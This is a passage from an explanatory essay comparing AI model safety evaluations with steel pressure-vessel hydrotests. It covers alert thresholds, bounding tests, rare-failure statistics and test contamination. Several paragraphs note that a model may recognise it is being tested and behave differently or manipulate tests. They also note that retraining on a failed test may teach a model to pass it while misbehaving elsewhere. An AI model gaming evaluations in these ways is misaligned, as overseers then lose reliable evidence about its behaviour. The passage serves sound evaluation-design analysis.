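Google DeepMind also allows for progress between assessments by setting alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that one model should trigger a warning before a later model becomes dangerous. If the length of hacking tasks that new models can handle doubles every three to five months, a buffer meant to last six months must cover roughly a two- to fourfold increase. Engineers make a similar allowance when they calculate how far a crack could grow before the next inspection.

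### Where the comparison fails

The steel calculations work because one variable, temperature, has a large effect that the Master Curve describes. The closest equivalent for AI models is AISI's curve of how progress on simulated attacks changes with token budget. It covers one condition and one type of task, and nobody can use it to predict the effect of a new tool or a team of agents.

Evaluators often do not even know which conditions are harsher. For abilities they usually do, since more computing time, more tools and fewer safeguards tend to help a model succeed. They can therefore design something close to a bounding test for hacking. Such a test is harder to design for behaviour, because a model that detects it is being tested can behave better or worse. When evaluators do not know whether each condition improves or worsens behaviour, they can only vary the conditions and report the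 range of results.

Another difference from steel is that an AI model may recognise a test. Using real conversations reduces this problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge where conversations came from, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real ones and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with almost all of those from traditional tests. This is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic to that model, but it does not show how the model would behave in rare situations that the conversations did not contain. Anthropic's policy also warns that future models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

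The most serious difference is that a passed hydrotest rules out all cracks above a certain size at the test load and temperature, whereas a passed evaluation does not rule out rare failures. A hydrotest loads every weld in the shell at once, but an evaluation samples only some of the things a model might do. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour under the same conditions is probably below 0.3 per cent, but the result sets no limit for other conditions. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 400,000 messages is rarer than that, but would still happen two or three times a day in a service handling a million messages daily.

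In other respects, AI evaluators are better off than vessel engineers. Each vessel needs its own hydrotest because its flaws are different. Copies of a model are identical, so one set of results applies to all of them under the same settings. Evaluators can also test a model far beyond normal use without destroying it, while engineers risk fracturing a vessel when they test it cold. They can repeat a test thousands of times if they have the computing power.

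When a developer retrains a model that has failed a test, the training may remove the fault, or it may teach the model to pass that test while behaving as before elsewhere. A vessel's owner can repeat the same hydrotest after a repair, but a developer that has trained a model on a failed test needs new test cases to find out whether the fault is gone. The code lists keeping test material out of training as one way to show that results are sound, and it bars companies from training on outside evaluators' test runs without permission.
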